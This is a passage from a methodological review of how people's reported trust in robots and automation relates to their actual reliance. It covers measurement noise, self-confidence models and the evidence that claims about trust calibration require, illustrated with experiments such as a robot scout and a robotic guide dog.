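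Few of the experiments described here separate differences between people from changes within each person. All the correlations with reliance that Patton averaged compare different people. Ranes and colleagues measured trust and use four times per aviator, but a single estimate of how trust relates to use can mix differences between aviators with changes in each one. Chen and colleagues' table-clearing experiment comes closer. Its model let each person's beliefs about the arm change with their trust, but this improved its predictions only slightly.

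Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, tracked changes from each person's starting point. (They are not the Guo and Wu who separated reliance loss from discrimination loss.) Participants and a robot arm took turns stacking ten blocks into a pyramid. Participants moved their blocks by remote control and did the task once watching directly, once through cameras, and once with the camera images upside down. They answered five of Muir's items at the start and after each version of the task.

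The researchers also used what they call a dictator game, after an economics experiment in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money. The paper does not explain the rules, but participants seem to have divided the ten blocks between themselves and the robot, so the choice resembles delegation.

With the Muir scores converted to the game's scale, the two measures differed significantly at the start but not after the tasks. On average, people reported more trust in the robot on the questionnaire after the upside-down version, which was the hardest, than after the direct one (*p* = 0.049). They also gave the robot more to do in the game (*p* = 0.021).

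Although the hardest version of the task produced the most trust overall, the people in it whose mental workload had risen most from its starting level tended to show smaller gains in trust, on both the questionnaire and the game. The two measures agree in both comparisons, but this does not show whether the people whose ratings rose were the same people who gave the robot more blocks. Correlating each person's change in rating with their change in the game would test this directly.

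Guo and colleagues report 54 participants, but the averages in their appendix fit a group of 11. The average starting rating for the robot's competence, for example, is 5.0909, which is 56 divided by 11, and no set of 54 whole-number ratings has that average. If the main results also come from 11 people, they are much less certain than results from 54 people would be.

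## Why do reported trust and reliance diverge?

Reported trust and reliance may diverge because trust isn't the only reason people use or avoid a robot. A person may trust a robot and still have good reason to do the job by hand, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. The divergence may also come from measurement: trust may guide what people do, but the ratings and behaviour scores are too noisy or too poorly matched to show it. A better questionnaire would help only with the measurement problem. Most of the evidence for the first explanation comes from automation other than robots, and most of the evidence for the second comes from psychological tests of attention and self-control.

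### Trust minus self-confidence

A person who can either use a robot or do the job by hand has to judge both the robot and their own skill, but a trust questionnaire covers only the robot. In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice plant and rate their trust in its automation after each of 60 trials over three days. Patton lists three correlations between trust and use from this work. All are slightly negative, from −0.23 to −0.17, but with 18 people they are also compatible with a modest positive link. Lee and Moray, and later Riley, pointed to self-confidence as the missing factor. People tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust their own skill.

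Gao and Lee turned this idea into a model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, set out. Leaving out the random terms, trust after event *n* is

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *B*(*n*),

where *B* is how capable the person currently believes the automation to be, and *s* sets how quickly trust catches up with that belief. Self-confidence follows the same rule, with the person's belief about their own ability in place of *B*. The preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence.

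In an invented example, Quinn and Rosa both trust a robot arm at 60 out of 100. They then watch it work on someone else's table and come to believe that its capability is 90. If *s* is 0.2, their trust rises to 66 after one event and 70.8 after two. Quinn starts using the arm after the second event, because Quinn's trust now exceeds Quinn's self-confidence of 70. Rosa's self-confidence is 95 and her trust cannot rise above 90, so she will always work by hand. They behave differently despite having the same level of trust. Quinn's first rise in trust, of 6 points, also has no effect on behaviour, while the smaller second rise, of 4.8 points, leads Quinn to switch to the arm.

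Patton's own experiments support the idea that reliance depends on the difference between trust and self-confidence. In a simulated warehouse, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. Making the task harder did not change their self-confidence and, as the model would predict, did not change how much they used the automation. In a later experiment on detecting hostile ships, use varied with changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence, and also with how demanding people found the task.

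However, the largest study here, Drzakowski (2005), did not find that self-confidence affects reliance. In a simulated airport security task, 253 students searched X-ray images for guns and knives and could call on an automatic screener. Trust predicted use of the screener, but self-efficacy, which is a person's belief in their own ability to do the task, did not, and neither did its interaction with trust. A sample of that size would probably have detected a correlation of 0.2, so self-confidence may matter less in some tasks than in others.

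The difference between trust and self-confidence ratings might also predict behaviour better than trust alone because some people choose high numbers on every scale. Subtraction removes the effect of that habit, which could improve the prediction even if self-confidence had no influence on the decision.

If self-confidence affects reliance, people can rely on a robot too much or too little even when they judge it correctly. Patton reports that Riley found no correlation between how accurately people worked by hand and how much they used automation, although their confidence in their own work did influence use.

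### Workload

People who have too much to do may accept help from a system they don't trust. Ranes and colleagues' flight simulator offered automation whenever an aviator's performance on a subtask dropped too low. Aviators rated their workload at 20.8 on average when they accepted the offer and 15.9 when they did not. Workload significantly predicted whether they accepted, but trust ratings did not. The researchers did not randomly assign workload to individual offers, so another factor, such as how badly the subtask was going, may have led aviators both to report a higher workload and to accept the offer.

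Experiments that vary workload deliberately have given mixed results. Patton found three that also measured trust and behaviour:

- Chien and colleagues found more trust and more compliance with alerts when people had more to do, but more reliance on silence when they had less.
- Zhang and Yang found no change in trust or reliance, although busier people looked less at the automated task.
- Karpinsky and colleagues found that people under a higher workload looked less at the automated task and also trusted the automation less.

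The last two results make gaze harder to use as a measure of trust. A busy person looks less at everything, so a researcher who took less looking as a sign of more trust would have reached the opposite conclusion from Karpinsky and colleagues.

### Stakes, effort and freedom to choose

Reliance can change with the stakes while trust stays the same. With the same belief about a robot, someone can reasonably let it take a plastic bottle but stop it from taking a wine glass. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation* found that motivation and, to a lesser extent, stress also changed how people relied on a highly reliable AI partner, but had little or no effect with an unreliable one. People took longer to reject advice than to accept it, and took longest when they were motivated and under high stress.

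People are slower to switch between manual control and automation when switching takes effort. If Quinn has to cross the room to start the arm, and does so only when trust exceeds self-confidence by 10 points, the switch comes after five events instead of two. Patton describes evidence that people who can choose among several levels of automation tend to pick one and stay with it. People who had seven hours of training switched more often than newcomers, partly because switching took them less mental effort. A steady reliance rate in a short experiment may therefore reflect unfamiliar controls more than steady trust.

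Hoff and Bashir, whose 2015 review Patton draws on, propose that the link between trust and reliance weakens when people can't tell how much the automation is helping them, or when they have little freedom to decide whether to use it. The warehouse in which every parcel arrives by robot is an extreme case of the second condition. Many real workplaces meet these conditions, so trust ratings should predict reliance less well there than in a laboratory where people can choose freely.

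Parasuraman and Riley concluded that people's use of automation is hard to predict because trust, workload and risk interact, and because people differ greatly from one another.

### When does trust carry the effect of errors to behaviour?

A system's errors could change behaviour directly or by lowering trust. Researchers try to separate these two effects with mediation analysis. Suppose a rise in false alarms lowers trust by 10 points and compliance by 20 percentage points. If each extra point of trust is associated with 0.5 percentage points more compliance among people facing the same false-alarm rate, then lower trust accounts for 10 × 0.5 = 5 percentage points of the drop in compliance, and the other 15 are not explained by trust.

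Chancey and Handley proposed that trust mediates the effect only when people have a clear choice and take some risk. To test this, they had 88 people fly a simulated aircraft while responding to a warning system. Each person used a 90% reliable version and a 60% reliable one. For half of them the errors were mostly false alarms, and for the other half mostly misses. Half faced a high risk and half a low one.

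False alarms reduced compliance with alerts, and trust accounted for part of this effect. Misses reduced reliance on silence, but the evidence favoured trust playing no part in that effect. When the researchers separated trust into beliefs about performance, process and purpose, some of these beliefs linked false alarms to behaviour, but only in the high-risk group. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016) reports that the links ran in sequence, starting with beliefs about performance.

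The same warning system can therefore produce one behaviour that depends on trust and another that does not. People may ignore alerts because false alarms have made them suspicious, and check the instruments during silence because they have learned that the system misses problems. A trust questionnaire would help explain only the first behaviour. The restriction to high risk also fits Lee and See's definition, in which trust matters only when a person has something to lose. This restriction is less certain than the main result, because each combination of risk and error type had only about 22 people.

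Timing is also a problem for mediation analysis, because if people rate their trust at the end, their earlier behaviour may have shaped the rating. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics* (2015), 44 people rated their trust halfway through an experiment. Trust accounted for part of reliability's effect on how often people agreed with the system, but not for reliability's effect on how quickly they responded. Measuring trust before the behaviour rules out the possibility that the behaviour shaped the rating. But as with Maehigashi and Yamada's waiting times, it does not show that trust caused the behaviour, because a cautious person might give low ratings and also reject more alerts.

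### Questions that do not match the act

The simplest measurement cause is that a questionnaire and a decision often concern different things. The questionnaire item "The system is reliable" covers everything a robot arm does, while the decision to rely on the arm may concern one wet glass. Lee and See cite research that found no reliable relationship between trust in people generally and trust in a particular person. Reported trust and reliance agreed more closely in the maze experiments, where participants explained a single choice, which also suggests that matching the question to the act helps.

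Ratings and behavioural measures can also cover different periods. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* notes, from research on self-control, that questionnaires ask how people typically behave over many occasions, while a task tests how well they can perform on one. A worker's rating of a robot after a month of shared shifts summarises all of those shifts, so it may agree poorly with ten minutes of observed behaviour even if both are accurate.

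Ratings collected after a task can also misrepresent how much people trusted the robot during it. Someone might let a robot arm handle ten glasses, see it break the last one, and then report low trust. Their reliance was 100%, and their trust may have been high until the last few seconds. Heron and Lau interpreted their trust scores alongside behaviour because both of their scales asked people to look back. Even a well-timed rating measures trust at only one moment. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* points out that two people can have equal trust at that moment while their trust is changing in different ways. One may be regaining trust after a failure while the other is losing it, and they may well act differently a minute later.

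Retrospective trust ratings can also overstate the agreement between reported trust and reliance, as they may have in the maze experiments. Patton describes Sheridan's suggestion that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to trust it. If so, part of the correlation would come from reliance affecting trust.

Measures of trust may disagree because they track different timescales. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two experiments with automated vehicles. In one, people rode in a self-driving golf cart, and their ratings, behaviour and heart rate showed little agreement, which the researchers suspected was due to differing timescales. In the other, people looked more at an automated parking system that they trusted less. Eye movements follow attention from moment to moment, while the heart measures covered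 about 20 seconds after an incident and may also reflect stress.

Participants may also want to please the experimenter. This could weaken the agreement between reported trust and reliance if they praise the robot on the questionnaire but still stop it when it matters. It could strengthen the agreement if the most obliging people both give high ratings and leave the robot alone, since taking over from a researcher's robot can feel as impolite as criticising it. Finding the direction of the bias therefore requires a test, such as comparing answers that the experimenter will see with anonymous ones.

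### Noisy scores and little variation

Psychologists also use the word "reliability" for the consistency of a score. A score's reliability in this sense is the share of the variation between people that reflects lasting differences and not chance. To keep it apart from a robot's reliability, it can go by the name of score reliability. When scores are noisy, the correlation between them shrinks according to a formula that goes back to Spearman:

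observed correlation = true correlation × √(score reliability of measure 1 × score reliability of measure 2).

If trust and reliance truly correlate at 0.50, trust ratings have a score reliability of 0.90 and a count of interventions has 0.40, the researcher will observe

0.50 × √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30.

Trust could account for 25% of the variation in reliance but seem to account for only 9% if the measures give inconsistent scores. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* demonstrated this effect with real data by repeatedly drawing small portions of people's results on pairs of psychological measures. The correlations were lower on average when the portions were too small to give consistent scores.

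The figures of 0.90 and 0.40 are invented, but *Self report and behavioral measures* (2020) observes that behavioural measures typically have low score reliability while self-reports often have high score reliability. Lighting, noise, mood and the presence of other people add chance variation to behaviour. More trials raise score reliability. If ten decisions per person give 0.40, forty similar decisions give 0.73, and the observed correlation in the example rises from 0.30 to 0.40. But trust may change while people make the extra decisions.

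Score reliability also falls when people behave alike. In a group whose long-run reliance rates average 50%, with ten recorded decisions per person, score reliability is about 0.66 if those rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, but about 0.09 if the standard deviation is 5 points. In the second case, nearly all of the recorded differences between people are due to chance. A true correlation of 0.50 would then appear as 0.14, close to the average that Patton found across published studies.

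A trust score can easily fail to predict reliance in a well-designed experiment. *The reliability paradox* shows that psychological tasks with strong, repeatable effects often measure differences between people poorly. For example, if a robot starts failing and everyone intervenes about 30% more often, the effect of failure is easy to detect because people respond alike, but that leaves little variation for a trust score to predict. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* offers the same explanation for the weak links it found between questionnaires and a task in which people had to stop an action they had begun.

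Noise probably does not explain all of the divergence. With score reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.40, Patton's average correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of only 0.25. To reach 0.50, the behaviour scores would need a reliability of about 0.10, which requires short sessions and people who differ very little. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* made such a correction for tests of attention, using measured reliabilities. This raised correlations between two scores from the same test from about 0.3 to about 0.5, still far from 1. For self-control, *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* concludes that ratings and tasks disagree mainly because they assess different aspects. Researchers who study trust in robots could show how much noise matters in their own data by reporting the score reliability of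 their behavioural measures alongside the alpha of their questionnaires.

### Rising together in every person

Self-confidence can hide the link between trust and reliance even when the scores contain no noise. In the invented data below, four people work with a robot arm in three sessions. Each person's reliance, in per cent, is exactly 50 plus their trust minus their self-confidence.

| | Self-confidence | Trust in sessions 1, 2, 3 | Average trust | Reliance in sessions 1, 2, 3 | Average reliance |
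|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sami | 40 | 30, 40, 50 | 40 | 40%, 50%, 60% | 50% |
| Tess | 20 | 30, 40, 50 | 40 | 60%, 70%, 80% | 70% |
| Uma | 60 | 50, 60, 70 | 60 | 40%, 50%, 60% | 50% |
| Viktor | 40 | 50, 60, 70 | 60 | 60%, 70%, 80% | 70% |

Every time someone's trust rises by 10 points, their reliance rises by 10 points, so the correlation within each person is 1. Across the four people, however, the correlation between average trust and average reliance is zero. Uma trusts the arm more than Tess does but relies on it less, because she is far more confident in herself. In this group, people who trust the arm more also tend to be more confident in themselves, so the increase in reliance from trust is cancelled out by the decrease from self-confidence.

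Pooling all 12 pairs of numbers would give a correlation of 0.40, which describes neither the differences between people nor the changes within them. In real data, even a correlation of 1 within each person would not prove that trust increases reliance, because the arm could have improved between sessions and raised both.

### Is behaviour a better measure of trust?

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from the weak link between reported trust and reliance. Ranes and colleagues conclude that the field needs measures of trust "that capture behavior rather than belief". Their best argument is that an act, unlike a rating, has consequences. For example, an aviator who hands over a tracking task puts their own performance at risk. Behaviour can also be recorded continuously without interrupting the task.

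The opposing view is that behaviour has too many causes to serve as a measure of trust. Lee and See warn that treating trust as a behaviour confuses the effects of trust with those of workload, self-confidence and situational awareness. Stites and colleagues add that two people can both decide to rely on a system when only one of them finds it trustworthy. Chancey (2013), in a thesis on trust as a link between systems and responses, also urges caution about defining trust as behaviour.

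The aviators' results favour this second view. The aviators handed over some subtasks more than others and accepted more offers when they were busy. If handing over a task measures trust, they trusted the automation more for tracking than for communications. That is possible, but the differences between the two tasks explain the result at least as well.

Defenders of behavioural measures can argue that if everyone faces the same task, stakes and controls, differences in reliance should reflect trust more closely. However, people bring different amounts of self-confidence to the same task, so researchers still need self-reports to account for it. Defenders can also argue that ratings are affected by things other than trust, such as a robot's friendliness. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues take a middle position, calling reliance an imperfect proxy that generally correlates positively with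 trust.

In the study of French students' socio-emotional skills, questionnaires predicted related outcomes better than a behavioural task did, contrary to what researchers had expected. The result comes from schools rather than work with robots, but it is a reason not to assume that a measure is more valid because it records what people do.

Researchers disagree partly about how to define trust. CREST's *A to Z of Trust* notes that some treat it as choice behaviour, while most separate a willingness to take a risk from actually taking it. Defining trust as the act of relying makes trust and reliance identical, so researchers can no longer ask whether one leads to the other. Patton gives a practical reason to keep them separate. An operator who distrusts a system but has to depend on it may suffer more stress and spend more time checking it than a colleague who trusts it, even if both use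 it equally, and researchers would have to measure the attitude itself to detect the difference.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Most studies measure trust once, with a general scale, and compare it with a short record of behaviour, so almost any of the causes above could produce a weak correlation. Changing one feature at a time would separate these causes. The table gives the results each group of explanations predicts for people working beside the table-clearing arm.

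| Change to the experiment | If the gap has a real cause | If measurement creates the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Make the glasses harder to carry by hand, but no harder for the arm | Reliance rises although trust does not | Reliance changes only if trust does |
| Ask about the next glass instead of the arm in general | Agreement hardly improves | Agreement improves clearly |
| Record four times as many decisions per person | Agreement hardly improves | Agreement rises roughly as the attenuation formula predicts |
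| Let people answer anonymously | Agreement hardly changes | Agreement changes |

Both groups of causes can operate at once, so the size of each change matters more than whether it occurs. Asking participants about the next glass may also push them to act consistently with their answer. The researcher can check for this by asking only a random half of them and comparing how often each half intervenes.

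To test why subtracting self-confidence from trust helps predict reliance, researchers could also ask participants to rate something irrelevant, such as their confidence in tomorrow's weather forecast. If subtracting that rating predicts reliance equally well, the subtraction works by removing differences in how people use rating scales. If only subtracting self-confidence helps, people probably do compare the robot arm with themselves.

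To test whether trust itself changes behaviour, the researcher has to change trust without changing what the arm does. One way is to give a random half of participants a truthful summary of the arm's earlier tests, then have everyone work with the same arm on the same objects. Varying the stakes and the position of the stop button as well, in every combination, would test Chancey and Handley's two conditions directly. The summary should change interventions most when the glasses are real and the button is within reach, and hardly at all when nothing can break or when participants must walk across the room to stop the arm.

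## Which measure does a calibration claim need?

The right measure depends on what a researcher wants to claim. The table pairs six common claims with the least evidence that would support each one.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| People trust the robot more | Scores on a trust scale, compared between similar groups or before and after a change |
| People know how reliable it is | Their estimates of its success rate at a stated task, and its measured success rate at that task |
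| People tell its strong tasks from its weak ones | Separate estimates and separate success rates for tasks that differ in reliability |
| People rely when it is right and step in when it is wrong | Decisions about individual attempts, including successes and failures, with both error rates |
| The team does better | The joint result, compared with whatever the team is supposed to be better than |
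| Calibration lasts | The same evidence about the person and the robot, collected again after a delay |

The claim that people trust a robot more is not a calibration claim, because it leaves out what the robot can do. For that reason, Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies that supported only this claim. It may still be worth making, for example if a hospital wants to know whether its nurses have come to trust a delivery robot more.

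Even a claim that trust increased needs a trust scale, because fewer interventions do not establish higher trust. Chen and colleagues' trust-aware arm reduced interventions, but trust scores did not differ significantly. *Trust*, Law and Scheutz's (2019) review of 33 papers on trust in robots from 2018 and 2019, still lists this result as higher trust because it counts interventions as an objective measure of trust.

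To show that people know how reliable a robot is, a researcher has to compare their estimates with either the robot's long-run success rate or the success rate each person saw. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time, but one participant sees 12 successes in 15 attempts. If that participant estimates 80%, the estimate matches what they saw but is 10 points below the robot's long-run rate.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, which studied an AI system for skin lesions rather than a robot, compared 418 people's judgements with the quality of the 15 predictions each of them had seen. The set of predictions people saw explained much more of the variation in the results than how the researchers had introduced the system. People also struggled to distinguish their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or accuracy, even though accurate estimates earned a bonus. Asking for a success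 rate gives an answer in the right unit, but people may still base it on a general feeling.

Law and Scheutz describe two experiments, by Shu and colleagues and by Soh and colleagues, in which people saw a robot perform some tasks and then rated their trust in it for others. Trust carried over more readily to similar tasks than to different ones, and to simple tasks than to difficult ones. These results show that people distinguish between tasks, but to show that they do so correctly, researchers would also need the robot's success rate at the tasks people had not seen. Setting an object down next to another may look as easy to a person as picking it up, but MolmoB0T was far better at picking objects up.

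To show that people rely on a robot at the right moments, a study has to vary the quality of the robot's advice or actions. In an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, also described by Law and Scheutz, nurses received good and bad suggestions about how to assign staff. They were more likely to accept bad suggestions from a computer than from a robot. If all the suggestions had been good, the experiment could have shown only how much advice the nurses accepted.

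A team's performance can improve without better calibration, for instance because the robot has become faster. The comparison also has to fit the claim. If the same team performs better with a new interface than with an older one, that shows the new interface helps. Showing that the team is worth having requires evidence that it outperforms both the person alone and the robot alone.

To claim that calibration lasts, researchers must retest the robot as well as the person, because a software update may have changed what the robot can do. Experience alone may not improve calibration. In the skin-lesion study, people's judgements did not become steadily more accurate over the 15 cases.

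Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, a person may step in at the right moments because the robot arm wobbles before it drops a glass, yet not know how often it drops one.

### What the experiment must include

Every calibration claim requires the researcher to measure the robot's capability or set it in advance. Testing one level of capability can show whether people's estimates of it are too high or too low. Varying the capability also shows whether their estimates respond to the change.

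People need to see the robot both succeed and fail, because they can over-rely on it only if it sometimes fails and under-rely on it only if it sometimes succeeds.

Participants also need a real option to decline. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people carried out a home robot's odd requests. Some complied because they were enthusiastic about taking part and saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. An experimenter can reduce this problem by having people practise refusing and making refusal as easy as acceptance. A few trials in which the robot is plainly wrong also help, because someone who follows it even then is probably obeying the experimenter or not paying attention.

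Participants need to have something at stake, and the stakes should resemble those in the setting the claim is about. Law and Scheutz describe a driving simulator in which Pedersen and colleagues gave people a small electric shock if the automated car crashed. People who believed a crash would lead to a shock took over more often, although the car drove no differently. An intervention rate from a simulator without consequences would therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in a real car.

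Claims about how calibration changes require repeated measurement, over a realistic period if they concern everyday use. Gul and colleagues reviewed studies of trust in assistive robots among older adults and found that most took place in laboratories and relied on self-reports, and that many recruited healthy people without age-related disabilities. Such studies provide little evidence about whether someone who depends on a robot at home will still judge it correctly after six months.

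### Two failures in twenty trials

Even a study that meets these conditions may contain too few failures. Suppose a person watches a 90% reliable robot arm carry 20 glasses and can stop it at any time. The arm should fail about twice, and with two failures the person's over-reliance rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the failures occur by chance, about 12% of sessions contain none, and those participants have no over-reliance score.

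The under-reliance rate has much finer resolution because it is based on about 18 successes. A study of a reliable robot could therefore detect a change in under-reliance but miss an equally large change in over-reliance.

A score based on two failures gives little information about one person. Suppose that in the long run Wanda lets 30% of the arm's failures happen and Xavier lets 70% happen. If each faces two failures, their scores will rank them correctly about 65% of the time, tie 26% of the time and rank them in the wrong order 8% of the time.

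The researcher can add trials, people or failures. The table assumes that people's long-run over-reliance rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The last two columns give the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

| Design | People | Trials each | Failures each | Standard error for one person with a true rate of 50% | Standard error of the group average |
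|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 90% reliable | 40 | 20 | 2 | 35 points | 6.0 points |
| More trials | 40 | 100 | 10 | 16 points | 3.9 points |
| More people | 200 | 20 | 2 | 35 points | 2.7 points |
| More failures, 50% reliable | 40 | 20 | 10 | 16 points | 3.9 points |

The design with more trials per person and the design with more people both use 4,000 trials in total. Adding people makes the group average more precise, so it is the better choice for comparing two interfaces, but each person's score stays as crude as before. Researchers need more failures per person to find out whether people who trust a robot more also over-rely on it more, and so do designers whose robot adapts to its user.

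Making the robot fail more often saves time but changes what people are judging. With Chen and colleagues' payoffs, people should leave wine glasses to a 90% reliable arm and take them from a 50% reliable one, unless they can tell which attempts will fail. Letting every failure happen is therefore the best policy with the 90% reliable arm, but it lowers their expected payoff with the 50% reliable one. Researchers can't use an over-reliance rate measured with the less reliable arm in place of the rate for the more reliable one.

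Saving the extra failures for the end only partly solves this problem. Suppose the arm succeeds in 18 of its first 20 attempts, and the researcher then adds ten attempts with five failures. By the end, the person has seen 23 successes in 30 attempts, or 77%, and should trust the arm less than they did after the first 20. Only the first few added failures test how people respond to a robot they believe is 90% reliable. The researcher should therefore ask for an estimate before the final block and analyse responses in the order they occurred.

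Adding trials at the original reliability avoids lowering the success rate, but people may get tired or learn to recognise failures they would have missed at first.

The failures also have to be comparable. Pagliarani and colleagues note that trust depends on the size of errors and on whether they come near the end of an interaction, and that one unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials. Two dropped bottles and two lunges towards a person's face are unlikely to affect trust equally, though both count as two failures. Giving each group the same failures in the same positions, or balancing the positions across people, keeps such differences from being mistaken for effects of the interface.

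### Wang, Pynadath and Hill's robot scout

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested whether a robot's explanations help people know when to trust it. They recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140. Each participant worked with a simulated robot on three missions to search a town of eight buildings. The robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant chose whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and meant the team had to search the whole town again.

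The researchers varied the robot's ability and what it told people. The robot was either always right or had a faulty camera that sometimes missed armed gunmen. Some participants heard only its verdict. Others also heard how confident it was ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. If the camera had detected nobody but the microphone had picked up an unfriendly conversation, participants who heard this had reason to doubt a verdict of "safe".

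In the table, trust is the average rating of the robot's ability on a scale from 1 to 7, and compliance is the share of decisions that matched the robot's verdict.

| Robot | Explanation | Trust | Compliance | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty | Sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
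| Always right | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Always right | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Always right | Sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

The results support the claim that explanations made people trust the faulty robot more. The explanations had no significant effect on trust in the robot that was always right, so the difference in trust between the two robots shrank from 2.08 points without explanations to 0.50 with sensor readings and 0.03 with confidence statements. A researcher who had only these ratings might well conclude that explanations made calibration worse.

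The decisions suggest the opposite. The faulty robot was wrong about 16.7% of the time, so someone who always followed it would have made about 83% correct decisions. People without explanations did worse than that. People with either kind of explanation did better, which they could only have done by rejecting some of the robot's wrong verdicts.

Wang and colleagues do not report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, but we can estimate them from their averages. People decide correctly when they follow a right verdict or reject a wrong one. The share of decisions in which they followed a wrong verdict is therefore half of (compliance − correct decisions + the robot's error rate). Without explanations, this is (74.2 − 71.9 + 16.7) / 2, or 9.5% of all decisions. Since 16.7% of verdicts were wrong, the over-reliance rate is 9.5 / 16.7, or 57%.

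| Faulty robot | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | 57% | 28% | 34% |
| Under-reliance rate | 22% | 4% | 9% |

Both kinds of error fell, which the compliance rate could not have shown. These figures are approximate because people who restarted a mission faced some buildings more than once, which may have changed the robot's share of errors. But the order of the groups is the same for any share from 10% to 20%. The robot made about four errors in 24 buildings, so the figures are much more informative about groups than about individuals.

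The results support the claim that explanations helped people rely on the faulty robot when it was right and reject its verdict when it was wrong. The robot that was always right could not have provided this evidence, because following it was the same as deciding correctly. Even across both robots, compliance and correct decisions correlated at 0.96, which Wang and colleagues attribute to errors being rare.

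"Correct" is also a crude standard here, because it treats wearing unnecessary gear as being as bad as a fatal mistake. If a restart adds ten minutes and wearing the gear adds one, people should wear the gear whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%. When the faulty robot said "safe", that chance was at least 16.7%, because its only errors were calling dangerous buildings safe. Without further information, people's best choice was to wear the gear every time. Some of the apparent under-reliance in the group without explanations may therefore have been sensible caution.

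Wang and colleagues suggest that trust in the faulty robot rose so much because explanations made the robot more useful, so it deserved more trust. Their companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), supports this with another version of the robot that reported only its chemical sensor and camera readings. Its users could not tell when the camera had missed someone. Their trust in the faulty robot averaged 4.28, about the same as without explanations, and they completed only 43% of their missions.

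The suggestion is plausible, but it makes the robot's capability harder to define. If capability means the share of verdicts the robot gets right, the faulty robot was equally capable with and without explanations, and the extra trust was unwarranted. If it means how much the robot helps someone decide, explanations made it more capable. Researchers need to choose a definition before they can say whether a rise in trust improved calibration.

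The experiment also supports the claim that the team did better, but only compared with using the same faulty robot without explanations. Nobody searched the town without a robot, so the experiment can't show whether the faulty robot was worth having.

The experiment does not support the other claims. Participants did not estimate how often the robot was right, so the experiment does not show that they knew its reliability. They did report understanding the robot better, but so did those who heard only confidence statements, which contain no information about how the robot works. Participants also did not rate the camera and the other sensors separately, so the experiment does not show whether they knew how reliable each one was. Wang and colleagues suggest testing this knowledge by having people choose between chemical protection and body armour. The researchers also averaged trust over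 three missions in one session, so the results do not show whether calibration lasted.

The way participants were recruited weakens all of these comparisons. According to the companion paper, the participants without explanations took part in an earlier round than those who received confidence statements or three sensor readings. All 18 people excluded for incomplete data had received some kind of explanation. The groups may therefore have differed in who took part and who finished. Such differences could explain part of the gap of more than 40 percentage points in completed missions, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

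### A guide dog that explains itself

A recent study of a robot guide dog measured trust but neither reliability nor reliance. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot lead 12 people along a hallway while a language model described the robot's actions in eight words or fewer. Two participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. Everyone tried three versions. One described only obstacles, a second added the planned route, and a third used more camera frames and spoke every two seconds instead of every three.

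After each walk, participants gave five-point ratings on 14 items adapted from Schaefer's trust scale. Trust differed significantly between the versions overall (*p* = 0.034). It averaged 3.81 for the second version and 3.49 for the third, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.063).

At most, these results support the claim that people trusted some versions more than others. Even that difference partly reflects the scale's items, which include whether the robot provides appropriate information, because this is what the researchers varied. Heron and Lau's version of Schaefer's scale similarly has participants rate what percentage of the time the robot gave feedback and communicated appropriately. This overlap probably contributes to the 0.95 correlation that Young and colleagues found between trust and satisfaction with the explanations.

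The study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. The robot sometimes announced turns that did not exist, but only in the two versions that described the route. Some participants also bumped into walls or support beams, which the robot's software did not detect. Young and colleagues point out that the collisions occurred with all three versions, so they probably affected each one similarly. That helps when comparing trust between versions, but not when judging whether trust in any of them was too high.

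Both participants who were blind or visually impaired said that the robot's definite wording made it more trustworthy, and one said "it wasn't guessing". Definite wording is a good reason for trust only if the robot is right. Suppose that eight in ten announced turns exist, but a user expects all ten to exist because the robot sounds certain. The user overestimates the robot's accuracy by 20 percentage points, yet the higher score on a trust scale looks like an improvement.

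Young and colleagues could have tested calibration with few changes to the study, by counting the correct and false announcements in each version and asking participants how many of the next ten they expected to be correct. To study reliance, they could also have let participants stop and check the way with a cane, and recorded whether participants did so more often after false announcements than after correct ones.

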